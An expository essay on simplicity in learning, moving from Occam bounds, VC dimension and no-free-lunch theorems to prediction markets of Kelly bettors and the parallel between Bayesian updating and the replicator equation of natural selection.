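Endress argues that the formal simplicity of a task generally doesn't predict how easily people learn it. For example, people notice mirror symmetry more easily than two copies of a shape side by side, although mirroring the shape takes an extra operation. Animals readily learn to associate a taste with sickness but hardly ever with pain, and they do the reverse with sounds and lights. Each association involves the same operation, so a description length that ignores what is being associated cannot explain the difference.

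Endress's own experiments with Marc Hauser support a similar point. Seven-month-old infants can learn the pattern in "dubaba", where the last two syllables are the same, and apply it to new syllables. Adults in the experiments could learn such patterns for categories of meaning, like animals and clothes, but not for nouns and verbs. Endress concludes that learning depends on which mechanisms people have, and that they prefer simple explanations only when these are also easier to process.

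He also criticises a model by Brent and Cartwright that divides continuous speech into words by minimising description length. In a simplified version, the description length is the number of words in the vocabulary, plus the letters needed to spell them, plus the number of words in the utterance. For "thedogbitesthedog", the total is 35 if every letter is a word, 19 if the whole string is one word, and 16 if the words are "thedog" and "bites". But Endress calculates that if learners heard "dog" repeated for a minute and then "pig" for a minute or so, the full model would favour units such as "dogdogdog", and longer exposure would produce still longer units. Brent and Cartwright had proposed their model only to show that speech contains enough information to find words, not as a realistic account of how infants do so.

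One reply is to infer the mental language from what people find easy instead of assuming it. Endress accepts that this is possible but says researchers who use Kolmogorov complexity don't usually do it. Researchers who model learning as a search for programs have come closer to doing so. The cognitive scientist Noah Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) modelled concepts as rules built from simpler parts, with a probability for each step of the construction, so longer rules generally start out less probable. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, then compared possible languages by how well they predicted people's learning curves. A rich set of logical operations fitted better than a minimal one.

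A program-based model can also learn its basic parts. In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) trained a model on characters from 30 alphabets and let it reuse their pen strokes to describe new characters. After seeing one example of an unfamiliar character, the model had to pick out the same character from 20 drawn by another person. It was wrong 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for people.

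These models answer Endress's objection only if the language is fixed before the test. Any pattern of easy and difficult tasks fits some code, because one can always give the easy tasks short codewords. Such a code would give the pairing of taste with sickness a short description and the pairing of taste with pain a long one, but this would only restate the observation that the first is easier to learn. The claim that people favour short descriptions gains support when a language inferred from one set of tasks predicts how difficult people will find another set.

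## What a preference for short hypotheses guarantees

Fixing a description language before the data arrive also lets a learner limit how much worse a short hypothesis can do on new data than on the sample. Statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies such limits, mostly deals with classifiers. A classifier's training error is the fraction of the sample it mislabels, and its true error is the probability that it mislabels a new example. The theory assumes all examples, old and new, come independently from one source, but it assumes nothing else about that source.

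### The Occam bound

Take a single classifier that someone chose before seeing the data. Each of the m examples in the sample is then like the toss of a coin that lands on "wrong" with a fixed probability. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the training error is misleadingly low:

P(true error − training error > ε) ≤ e^(−2mε²)

With 10,000 examples, for instance, the chance of a gap above 0.02 is at most about 1 in 3,000.

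A learner usually considers many classifiers and keeps one that fits well, so it is more likely to find one that fits by luck. The union bound covers this case. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The learner can therefore accept a total risk δ of being misled and divide it among the hypotheses. Suppose that a hypothesis with an L-bit description gets the share δ × 2^−L. By the Kraft inequality, the shares add up to at most δ. Setting Hoeffding's limit equal to the share gives

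2mε² = L ln 2 + ln(1/δ).

Solving for ε gives the Occam bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in the language satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m].

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term, or margin, grows with length as follows:

| Length of the hypothesis | Margin |
|---|---|
| 100 bits | 0.06 |
| 1,000 bits | 0.19 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.59 |

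A 100-bit classifier that mislabels 5% of the sample has a true error of at most about 11%, unless the sample is among the 5% of samples for which this bound fails. Halving the margin between the sample error and the bound takes four times as much data.

The bound works because few hypotheses can be short. There are at most 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, hypotheses with 100-bit descriptions. Each has at most about a 4 in 10^32 chance of a gap above 0.06. Multiplying the two numbers shows that the chance of any of them having such a gap is at most about 5%. The calculation doesn't assume that short hypotheses are true more often than long ones.

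A lookup table that memorises a label for every example takes at least m bits, so its margin is at least √(ln 2 / 2), or about 0.59, however large the sample is. Random guessing between two labels has an error of 0.5, so the bound does not show that the table predicts better than guessing.

As in MDL, the derivation applies only if the learner fixes the code before the data arrive. If a language happened to give one table a 1-bit name in advance, that table's margin of 0.014 would be valid, because a table chosen in advance is very unlikely to match 10,000 labels unless it really is accurate.

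Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, cautions that such guarantees concern the method before it sees the sample. Strictly speaking, we learn only that the selected hypothesis came from a reliable method. The guarantees also cover every possible source of data, including very strange ones, so they are often much looser than necessary.

### Capacity and uniform convergence

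The Occam bound requires a codeword for every hypothesis, which is impossible for a class such as all straight lines in a plane. For such a class, learning theorists count the different ways it can label the data.

Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of predicting from colour and softness whether a mango at a market is good. Each mango is a point in a square, and a classifier might draw a straight line and call everything on one side good. Three mangoes that aren't in a row can be labelled in eight ways, and some line produces each of them. With four mangoes at the corners of the square, no line can separate one diagonally opposite pair from the other. Other arrangements of four points also have labellings that no line can produce.

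The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, it is 3. Like the parametric complexity in MDL, it measures capacity. The class of all lookup tables can label any number of points in every possible way, so its VC dimension is infinite.

Low capacity matters because of a property called uniform convergence. The law of large numbers ensures that the training error of one fixed classifier approaches its true error as the sample grows. But a learner chooses its classifier after seeing the data, so the two errors must be close for every classifier in the class at once. A class has uniform convergence if, for any ε and δ, there is a sample size at which, for any data source, the training errors of all its classifiers are within ε of their true errors with probability at least 1 − δ.

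This justifies the simplest learning method, empirical risk minimisation, which picks the classifier in the class with the lowest training error. If every classifier's training error is within ε of its true error, the chosen classifier's true error is at most ε above its training error. Its training error is no higher than that of the best classifier, the one with the lowest true error. The best classifier's training error is at most ε above its own true error, so the chosen classifier's true error is within 2ε of the lowest in the class.

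Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis connected these ideas in 1971. In the modern version of their theorem for two labels, a class has uniform convergence if and only if its VC dimension is finite, and the necessary sample size is proportional to

(VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

Solving the Occam bound for m gives nearly the same formula, with L ln 2 in place of the VC dimension.

### A guarantee for classes

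These results support a preference for simple classes, but Sterkenburg argues that they do not support one for simple hypotheses. A small class can consist entirely of long hypotheses, as with the ten lookup tables fixed in advance. If a learner considers only 1,000 neural networks chosen beforehand, each with a million weights, then with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05 the margin is 0.022 for every network, the same as for any other 1,000 classifiers. The computer scientist Judea Pearl made this point in 1978, writing that simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis".

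Description length can accommodate this example, because a code can give each of the 1,000 networks a 10-bit name. The Occam bound then gives the same margin of 0.022. But a short description now means only that the learner put the network on a list of 1,000 beforehand. Sterkenburg and colleagues make a similar objection to bounds that give individual neural networks their own margins. The margins are narrow only if the networks that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, and that is an assumption about the problem.

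The number of parameters is a worse guide to capacity than description length. Classifiers that output 1 when sin(αx) is negative and 0 when it is positive have a single adjustable number, α, but their VC dimension is infinite. Suppose the inputs 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have the labels 1, 0 and 1. Writing the labels from right to left gives 101, and adding a final 1 gives 1011, which is binary for 11. Setting α = 11π produces exactly these labels. The same method works for any labels on any number of inputs in this sequence, so α can encode a lookup table of any size. Description length reflects this, because writing α down takes about one bit per label.

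Vapnik concluded from such cases that Occam's razor, understood as a preference for few parameters, is misleading. Sterkenburg replies that a hypothesis class that can fit almost any data is complex in an ordinary sense, even if it has few parameters.

A small class is only useful if it contains a good classifier. A class whose best member is wrong 40% of the time can have excellent uniform convergence, and the learner will then reliably find a classifier that is wrong about 40% of the time. Sterkenburg's defence of simplicity is therefore conditional. A learner that wants a guarantee should choose a class with as low a capacity as its existing beliefs about the problem allow. A learner that knows little can use structural risk minimisation, which ranks a series of increasingly rich classes and penalises the richer ones more. Neither method explains why some modern neural networks predict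 well despite fitting their training data perfectly, since their classes are too rich for these guarantees.

### No free lunch

The learner cannot use the mathematics to choose a good class either. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved what became known as the no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert took to show that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the idea with someone who eats oatmeal every morning and tries to predict whether it will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories. Any rule that predicts each day from the previous ones makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. A rule that expects the past to continue therefore has the same overall record as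 a rule that expects the opposite. If all eight histories are equally probable, every rule is wrong half the time on average.

The theorems extend this to classifiers by measuring error only on examples outside the sample. But the average has to treat all possible worlds as equally probable, which means the examples seen so far contain no information about the rest. The learner in the running example who kept every matching lookup table and favoured none was in the same position, and never got better than even odds. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that Wolpert has to justify this assumption and has not done so. The result that all algorithms are equal holds in a world where learning is impossible, so it gives little reason to think they are equal in ours.

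A weaker version needs no such assumption. For any fixed rule that turns data into predictions, there is a situation in which it does badly and another rule does well. In one textbook form, the learner sees at most half of the possible inputs. For some labelling, it does no better than guessing on the unseen half, so its expected error is at least 1/4. A rule that assumed the correct labelling would make no errors. Putnam gives another example by constructing a sequence that defeats a given predictor. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) proposes to make learning possible by excluding artificial cases in which the known labels have no bearing on the others.

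Sterkenburg and Grünwald mainly reply that many standard algorithms take a class of hypotheses as input along with the data, rather than being fixed rules that take only data. We can therefore judge these algorithms by how well they do with whatever class they receive. For a finite class and n examples, the expected true error of empirical risk minimisation exceeds the error of the best hypothesis in the class by at most √(ln(class size) / 2n). With 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 examples, this bound is about 0.019. It holds for every source of data, including those that the no-free-lunch theorems use.

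The opposite algorithm picks the classifier with the most errors on the sample and, by the same mathematics, converges on the worst member of the class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald find it absurd to call the two algorithms equally justified. The theorems do not conflict with this guarantee. If all labellings of a very large set of inputs are equally probable, nearly every classifier has an error close to 1/2, so the best and worst members of a small class hardly differ.

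The reply does not justify the choice of class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that any argument for a particular class rests on further assumptions, which need their own justification, and that this is the old problem of induction.

### Fewest changes of mind

All these guarantees concern prediction. The philosopher Kevin Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, asks instead how a preference for simplicity could help someone find the true theory. The goals differ because a learner with little data may predict better with an oversimplified theory than with the true one, whose many parameters it cannot estimate well.

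Kelly also rejects the Bayesian argument that flexible theories receive an automatic penalty. If a simple theory and a complex theory with k possible settings start with equal weight, each setting gets 1/k of the complex theory's share. A learner could just as well give every setting the same weight as the simple theory, and the penalty would disappear.

His own argument counts how often a learner has to retract an answer. Suppose a machine emits particles at irregular times and will stop after some finite number, and the learner has to work out the total. A learner who follows Ockham's razor always answers with the number seen so far, so it changes its answer at most once per particle.

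Suppose two particles have appeared, and a bolder learner answers "three". If no more appear, it must eventually go back to "two", or it will never reach the truth. A third particle can then appear and force it to return to "three". It has changed its mind twice since the second particle, while the Ockham learner has changed once. Any departure from the razor risks this extra reversal. Kelly compares the razor to a local resident who directs every lost driver to the highway, which saves them a U-turn even though the resident doesn't know where any of them live.

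The argument doesn't use a prior or assume that the true number is small. It also relies on a different kind of simplicity. A world with three particles can look like a world with two while the third stays hidden, but a third particle can never appear in a world with two. Kelly therefore calls the two-particle answer simpler, whatever language describes it, and claims that this makes his version immune to the grue problem.

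He extends the idea to statistics with a problem in which a learner must decide which of two averages differ from zero. Their true values are 0.05 and 0.005. The BIC selects more complex answers as the data grow, first "neither" at around 200 data points, then "one" at around 30,000, and "both" only after millions.

Some readers of an online exposition, *Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem*, objected that the rules of the game, and an opponent who always does the worst possible thing, seem designed to make this version of the razor win. That is a fair description of a worst-case argument. If particles usually came in threes, a learner that jumped from two to three would change its mind less often on average than one that followed the razor.

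Another reader imagined a device that has emitted one particle every ten seconds for a million seconds. Kelly's razor gives no reason to expect another particle ten seconds later. A defender answered that the razor would give one if the question were whether the device always emits on schedule, since a device that sometimes misses can produce the same record as one that never does. But then the answer depends on how someone poses the question. Kelly considers this an advantage, because the most efficient method depends on the task. It also means his argument gives little help to a learner who has to make decisions before knowing which questions will matter.

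The argument also limits the number of retractions but not their timing, so a learner could hold a false theory for a very long time and still be efficient in Kelly's sense.

### When every hypothesis is wrong

Bayesian learners often work with hypotheses that are all somewhat wrong. Grünwald and Langford proved in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that common forms of Bayesian and MDL classification can keep choosing badly in this situation, no matter how much data they receive.

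Their example has one good classifier and an infinite list of bad ones. Suppose the good one is wrong 20% of the time. The bad ones are always right on the 30% of examples that are easy for them. On the other 70%, each guesses independently, so each is wrong 35% of the time overall.

With 10,000 examples, about 7,000 are hard. Among the first 2^7,000 or so bad classifiers, one will probably guess all the hard ones correctly and fit the whole sample perfectly. Under the priors that Grünwald and Langford consider, naming the k-th classifier takes about log₂ k bits, so this one takes about 7,000 bits to name. The good classifier has a short name, but specifying which 2,000 of its labels are wrong takes about 7,200 bits. MDL therefore picks the lucky classifier, which will be wrong on 35% of new examples.

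More data will show that this classifier is bad, but by then another bad one further down the list will have fit the data well by chance. Both description lengths grow in proportion to the sample, so a bad classifier continues to be selected. Averaging over all the classifiers by posterior weight does not solve the problem. In the worst case that Grünwald and Langford construct, the error approaches 36% when 20% is achievable.

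The method fails because, when it turns classifiers into probabilities, it assumes that the best classifier is equally likely to be wrong on every input. That is false here because some examples are easy. The regret bound for mixtures still holds, but it limits log loss, and a learner with low log loss can still make many more mistakes than necessary.

One remedy is to minimise the Occam bound instead of the total description length. Grünwald and Langford proved that the error of the classifier chosen this way approaches the lowest in the class, for any prior that gives every classifier some weight. In the example, the lucky classifier has no training errors but a margin of 0.49. The good classifier has a training error of 0.20 and a margin of only a few hundredths, so its bound is much lower and the method chooses it.

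Grünwald later proposed a repair that stays closer to Bayes's rule. The learner raises each likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the prior, and uses the data to choose η. This makes the fit count for less relative to the prior. With η = 1/2, the good classifier's 7,200 bits for errors become 3,600, while the lucky one still takes 7,000 bits to name. But the learner then learns more slowly when one of the hypotheses is right, since at η = 1/2 it needs about twice as much data to shift the weights by the same factor.

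## Bayesian updating as a betting market and as natural selection

Bayes's rule moves weight from hypotheses that predicted badly to those that predicted well. A betting market moves money in a similar way, and under certain assumptions the two follow the same formula. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, proved this for prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The result holds even if the participants don't know Bayes's rule and never change their minds.

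### How much to stake

Suppose a contract costs q dollars and pays $1 if the next bit is a 1 and nothing if it is a 0. A bettor thinks the probability of a 1 is p, which is higher than q. Spending everything on the contract would maximise the bettor's expected profit, but a single loss would leave the bettor with nothing. In the running example, someone who bet everything on a change each time would have gone broke by the ninth bit.

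A Kelly bettor instead stakes the fraction of wealth that maximises its expected growth rate. (The name comes from John Kelly, who published the rule in 1956, not from the philosopher Kevin Kelly.) A bettor who stakes a fraction f has 1 + f(1 − q)/q times as much money after a 1, and 1 − f times as much after a 0. The expected logarithm of this growth is

p log(1 + f(1 − q)/q) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

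Setting its derivative to zero gives the best stake:

f = (p − q)/(1 − q).

A bettor whose p is lower than q buys the opposite contract, which costs 1 − q and pays $1 if the bit is a 0. The same calculation gives a stake of (q − p)/q. If p equals q, the bettor doesn't bet.

### The price and the payout

Suppose each hypothesis in the running example has one bettor who believes it, and each bettor starts with money equal to the hypothesis's prior weight, for a total of $1. In the first round, half the lookup-table bettors double their money and the other half lose everything, while the coin and alternation bettors break even. The table bettors together still have $0.25, and they are evenly divided over whether the second bit will be a 1.

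The second round needs a price. One contract of each kind pays out exactly $1 between them, and the two together cost $1, so a market with no fees and no subsidy has to sell equal numbers of both. Dividing each stake by the price of a contract gives the number that a bettor with wealth w buys. It is w(p − q)/(q(1 − q)) for those who favour a 1, and w(q − p)/(q(1 − q)) for those who favour a 0. The two totals are equal when

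Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − q) = 0.

The wealths add up to 1, so q = Σ wᵢpᵢ. The price is the average belief, weighted by wealth. Here it is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.60.

| Bettor | Wealth before | Probability of a 1 | Stake | Wealth after a 1 | Wealth after a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.083 on 0 | 0.417 | 0.625 |
| Alternation | 0.250 | 0.9 | 0.188 on 1 | 0.375 | 0.063 |
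| Tables that list a 1 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.125 on 1 | 0.208 | 0 |
| Tables that list a 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 on 0 | 0 | 0.313 |

Each contract for a 1 makes a profit of 1 − q if the bit is a 1. Multiplying by the number of contracts gives a profit of w(p − q)/q, so the bettor ends the round with

w + w(p − q)/q = w × p/q.

After a 0, the bettor's wealth becomes w × (1 − p)/(1 − q). The same formulas apply to bettors on the other side. Each payout therefore multiplies a bettor's wealth by the probability they gave to the outcome, divided by the outcome's price. Since the price is the weighted average of those probabilities, this is Bayes's rule. The second bit is a 1, so alternation's share rises from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.9/0.6 = 0.375.

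| Bayesian learner | Betting market | Alternation in round two |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Starting wealth | 0.25 |
| Likelihood | The bettor's probability for what happened | 0.9 |
| Mixture's prediction | Price | 0.60 |
| Posterior | Share of wealth after the payout | 0.375 |
| Description length | −log₂ of starting wealth | 2 bits |

The regret bound for mixtures also carries over, because no bettor can end up with more than all the money. But the market doesn't explain the last row, because whoever hands out the starting money decides, before any betting, whether short hypotheses get more of it. In a real market, traders may be rich because of earlier bets, an inheritance or a good salary, none of which has much to do with the length of their theories.

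### What the result assumes

The payout formula holds for a Kelly bettor at any price. If only some participants follow the Kelly rule, money still moves among them in the proportions Bayes's rule requires, as Beygelzimer and colleagues also found in simulations. The price formula holds only if everyone bets this way.

*Combinatorial Modelling and Learning with Prediction Markets* (Hu, 2012) reviews markets whose participants follow other betting rules. Under one rule, each bettor splits all their wealth among the outcomes in proportion to belief, whatever the prices. This gives the same average price and payouts as the Kelly rule. With 90% of its money on a 1 and 10% on a 0, alternation again ends round two with 0.375. Other rules combine beliefs differently.

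For example, Beygelzimer and colleagues note that bettors with constant absolute risk aversion produce a price that is a weighted geometric average of their beliefs. Two such bettors with equal influence and beliefs of 0.9 and 0.5 would set a price of 0.75, rather than the arithmetic average of 0.70. These bettors also stake the same amount however rich they are, so a good record doesn't give them more influence, and payouts don't affect later prices unless someone goes broke. Competition for money therefore produces Bayesian updating only if stakes grow in proportion to wealth.

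The proof also assumes that bettors are price takers, who ignore their own effect on the price. That assumption becomes unrealistic as one of them gets rich. By the end of the running example, the alternation bettor owns nearly all the money and more or less sets the price. Its stakes shrink because the price is close to its own belief. It stakes 75% of its wealth in round two and 16% in round nine, when the 1 repeats and it loses its stake.

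### A hundred bettors who never learn

Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors who started with equal wealth and bet repeatedly on the same kind of event. Each bettor had a fixed belief about the event's probability, drawn at random between 0 and 1. After 15 rounds the event had happened 10 times, and the richest bettors were those with beliefs near 2/3. The distribution of wealth closely matched a Beta distribution, the posterior that Bayes's rule gives for the event's probability after those 15 rounds.

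The match follows from the payout formula. Over the 15 rounds, the wealth of a bettor with belief p was multiplied by p ten times and by 1 − p five times, and everyone's wealth was divided by the same prices. Wealth was therefore proportional to p¹⁰(1 − p)⁵. A bettor with a belief of 2/3 had 2.3 times as much as one with a belief of 1/2, and about 20 times as much as one with a belief of 0.9. With many bettors, the price would be 11/17, or 0.65. In a run of 150 rounds, the price stayed very close to the observed frequency of the event, although no bettor changed their belief. The simulation illustrates the algebra and is not evidence about how people bet.

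### Betting less than the Kelly stake

Many gamblers consider the full Kelly stake too risky and bet only a fraction λ of it, a practice called fractional Kelly betting. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to betting the full stake with a more moderate belief:

p′ = λp + (1 − λ)q.

At a price of 0.60, an alternation bettor with λ = 1/2 stakes 37.5% of its wealth, just as a full Kelly bettor with a belief of 0.75 would. λ can thus express how much a bettor trusts its own belief compared with the market price. If a bettor's belief rests on 10 observations and it thinks the market price reflects 40, then under certain assumptions the right λ is 10/(10 + 40), or 0.2.

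Such trust in the market is often sensible. In an online contest called ProbabilitySports, the plain average of all predictions did better than 99.7% of participants. Taken to its limit, the same reasoning implies that a rational bettor among other rational bettors should set λ to 0 and not bet.

When bettors use different fractions, the price weights each bettor's belief by their wealth times their λ. If they all use the same fraction, the price in a given round is the same as before, but wealth moves more slowly. Each bettor's new share is then λ times the Bayesian posterior plus 1 − λ times their old share. With λ = 1/2, alternation's share would rise from 0.25 to 0.3125 in round two, halfway to the Bayesian posterior of 0.375. The lookup-table bettors who were certain of a 0 would keep half their money instead of losing all of it.

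In a simulation with λ = 0.2, the price was still fluctuating after 150 rounds. The price resembled a weighted frequency in which each result counts for 4% less than the one after it, so a result from 17 rounds earlier has half the weight of the latest. Beygelzimer and colleagues chose the 4% by hand to fit the curve. Wealth was also spread more evenly than in the corresponding Beta distribution. A market like this gives less weight to older evidence, which is a disadvantage if the source never changes but may help if it does.

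### Expert advice

Computer scientists study a more general version of this process under the name of prediction with expert advice. In each round, a forecaster hears predictions from several experts, combines them using weights, and then sees the outcome. As with the regret bound for mixtures, none of the experts has to be right. Many algorithms for this problem use multiplicative weights:

new weight ∝ old weight × 2^(−η × loss),

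where η sets how strongly each loss counts. If loss means log loss in bits and η is 1, the factor is the probability that the expert gave to the outcome, and the formula is Bayes's rule. With η below 1, it becomes the repair that Grünwald proposed for learners whose hypotheses are all wrong.

The formula also works with other kinds of loss. If the loss is the number of wrong guesses and η is 1, each mistake halves an expert's weight. In the running example, alternation makes one mistake on the fifteen bits after the first, and the coin, which can only guess, makes 7.5 on average. Alternation's weight relative to the coin's therefore grows by a factor of about 90, compared with 750 under Bayes's rule. The weights still shift towards experts with good records, but we can no longer interpret them as probabilities that an expert is right.

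*Bio-inspired feedback-circuit implementation of discrete, free energy optimizing, winner-take-all computations* uses equivalent formulas for inference and action. The exponent contains each hypothesis's log-likelihood in inference and each option's utility in action, so the same update also describes someone who gradually shifts towards choices that have had high utility. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that a bettor can also use the update to find a good λ, by treating its own belief and the market price as two experts. If the bettor starts with half the weight on each, it is guaranteed never to lose more than half its wealth.

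### The replicator equation

Biologists have a formula of the same kind for natural selection. In a population with several types of organism, where each type's fitness is the average number of offspring its members leave,

new share = old share × fitness / mean fitness.

This is the discrete replicator equation. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, and Harper (2010), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, independently pointed out that it matches Bayes's rule. A type's share corresponds to a hypothesis's weight, its fitness to the hypothesis's likelihood, and the mean fitness to the mixture's probability.

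For example, a population of 1,000 organisms might contain 500 coins, 250 alternators and 250 tables, with each type's fitness equal to the probability it gives to the bit that occurs. In round two, the coins leave 250 offspring, the alternators 225 and the tables 125. The alternators now make up 225 of the 600 organisms, or 37.5%. If every organism had ten times as many offspring, the shares would be the same.

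Writers disagree about what follows from the match. Campbell's *Universal Darwinism As a Process of Bayesian Inference* (2016) concludes that natural selection is a form of Bayesian inference. Shalizi makes the more modest claim that Bayesian updating is an especially simple instance of the replicator equation. Iacovacci's *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) agrees with Shalizi that Bayesian updating is the special case, since many systems grow in proportion to their size and follow this equation without inferring anything. For example, when savings accounts earn different interest rates, each account's share of the total changes according to the replicator equation.

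### What selection alone leaves out

The simplest replicator equation has no mutation, so it can only change the shares of types that already exist. With mutation, some offspring produced after selection belong to a different type from their parents. Akyıldız (2017), in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, showed that the extended equation is still a Bayesian calculation, but one that matches the prediction step for a hidden Markov model, in which the thing being inferred can change over time. Mutation rates correspond to the probabilities of those changes.

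The difference matters when the source of the data changes. Suppose a sequence alternates without a break for 1,000 bits and then turns into fair coin tosses. Under Bayes's rule, alternation leads the coin by almost 850 bits at the time of the change, and the coin needs about 1,150 tosses to catch up. If instead 1% of each type's offspring belong to the other type, the coin's share never falls below about 2%, and it catches up in roughly ten tosses. But this mutation also makes each prediction slightly worse while the source stays the same. If the alternation continued forever, the mutating population would lose about 0.014 bits more per bit of data than alternation itself, so its regret would grow without limit.

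Akyıldız concludes that evolution works more like a tracking algorithm than a learning one, because such a population soon loses information about all but the recent past. In his model, as in the example, mutation only moves organisms between types already on the list, whereas in nature it can also produce types not on the list.

Iacovacci thinks that mutation calls for a different analogy. He treats each mutation as a natural experiment, with the parent as the control and the mutant offspring as the treated subject. The change in mean fitness then has two parts, one from selection and one from the average effect of mutations. Bayes's rule contains only the selection part. Suppose half of a population has a fitness of 1 and half has 1.2. Selection raises the mean by 0.009 in one generation. If 5% of the fitter type's offspring mutate into the other type, mutation then lowers it by 0.005.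 Iacovacci's model covers only asexual organisms in an environment that doesn't change.

The fitness of a type can also depend on the rest of the population, whereas the likelihood of a hypothesis never depends on the other hypotheses. If predators learn to look for the most common colour of prey, a rare colour has an advantage only until it becomes common. No colour can then build a lasting lead the way a hypothesis that predicts well does. Harper therefore calls Bayesian inference a special case of the replicator equation.

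Real populations are also finite. The 250 table organisms in the example could carry at most 250 of the 65,536 possible tables, so the one that matches the data would almost certainly be missing from the start. Money is easier to divide, but a bettor would have trouble placing a bet with only 1/262,144 of a dollar.

### Is it only a change of labels?

Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change*, objected that the analogy with Bayes's rule provided "little more than a match of labels". One can call the initial population a prior and the next generation a posterior, but we learn nothing new about selection from this relabeling alone. Frank preferred to measure how much information a population gains about its environment when selection changes its composition. He left open whether the Bayesian analogy could be developed usefully.

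Harper's main application fits Frank's description. It concerns the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to encode data from one distribution with a code designed for another. Harper proved that a mix of types can resist small disturbances exactly when the divergence between that mix and any nearby population shrinks as the population evolves. This explains stability in terms of information, but Harper notes that versions of the theorem were already known.

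Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp (2025), in *Redefining Fitness*, tried to answer the objection. They accept that the equivalence had remained mostly formal, and propose defining a type's fitness as the probability it gives to the current state of the environment, multiplied by a factor that is the same for all types. The long-run growth rate of a type is then

average log of the common factor − entropy of the environment − divergence of the type's probabilities from the true ones.

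Only the last term differs between types, so selection favours the type whose probabilities are closest to the true frequencies. This ties fitness to the accuracy of these probabilities rather than to the number of offspring an organism happened to have, which avoids the complaint that "survival of the fittest" is circular. In Bayesian terms, this is the familiar result that the hypothesis with the lowest average log loss wins.

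Bettencourt and colleagues' first application is less convincing. A population has two tasks, and the environment has two states. An individual has a fitness of 2 if its task suits the current state and 1/2 if it doesn't. These fitnesses are the probabilities 4/5 and 1/5, each multiplied by 5/2. They conclude that the share of the population on each task will come to match how often each state occurs. But this requires individuals to switch tasks when the environment changes, whereas in the replicator equation offspring inherit their parents' task. With inheritance, if one state occurs in 600 of 1,000 generations, the type suited to it gains on the other by a factor of 4²⁰⁰ and takes over almost completely.

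They also derive conditions under which cooperation spreads, including one that resembles the biologist William Hamilton's rule. In its basic form, cooperation spreads if its benefit, multiplied by how strongly a partner's cooperation depends on one's own, exceeds its cost. The derivation is short and extends to populations divided into groups, but it relies on taking logarithms of the payoffs and never uses the requirement that a hypothesis's probabilities sum to 1.

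A hypothesis's probabilities must sum to one, so it cannot give every possible outcome a higher probability than another hypothesis does. But one type can be fitter than another in every environment. In *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026) proved that when one strategy dominates another in this way, no set of hypotheses has log-likelihoods that match the standard payoffs, even after adjusting for factors common to all strategies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting pays better than cooperating whatever the other player does, so the payoffs in Bettencourt and colleagues' main example cannot be likelihoods in the strict sense unless the cooperator assigns some probability to an outcome that never happens.

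Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also studied a logarithmic payoff that allows a Bayesian interpretation in every game. With this payoff, players end up cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma and defecting in a game where cooperating is always the better choice. Forcing the Bayesian interpretation onto these games reverses the outcomes that standard theory predicts.

The analogy has been more useful for taking ideas from biology to statistics than the reverse. *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* (2024) applies models of selection and mutation to filters whose model is wrong. Filters are methods for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. Shalizi says he first found his theorems through the analogy. They describe what Bayesian updating does when every hypothesis is false and each observation may depend on earlier ones. Under certain conditions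 on the prior and the source, weight moves towards the hypotheses with the lowest long-run log loss, as selection moves a population towards the fittest types. All but one of the main theorems would also hold for multiplicative weights with other losses, provided the average loss converges.

Shalizi's example is a source that produces 1s only in blocks of even length, separated by any number of 0s. Each hypothesis predicts the next bit from a fixed number of previous bits and never gives any bit a probability of zero. All of them are wrong, since a block can be longer than any fixed memory. With a suitable prior, weight keeps moving to hypotheses with longer memories, and every hypothesis eventually loses its weight to a better one. The mixture's predictions still converge to the true probabilities. But the mixture always gives the sequence 010 a positive probability, although the source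 can never produce a single 1 between two 0s.

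## Which learners survive in a market

The Kelly bettors who reproduced Bayes's rule never changed their own beliefs, but real traders learn. A trader who has more to estimate from the data predicts worse at first and so loses money. Competition might therefore favour simple learners even if everyone starts with the same wealth.

### The market selection hypothesis

In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that firms don't have to calculate well to succeed. Those that make profits survive, whether the profits come from skill or luck. He compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if all the runners are loafing. Three years later Milton Friedman defended the assumption that firms maximise profits on similar grounds, arguing that firms that happen to behave that way will prosper and grow.

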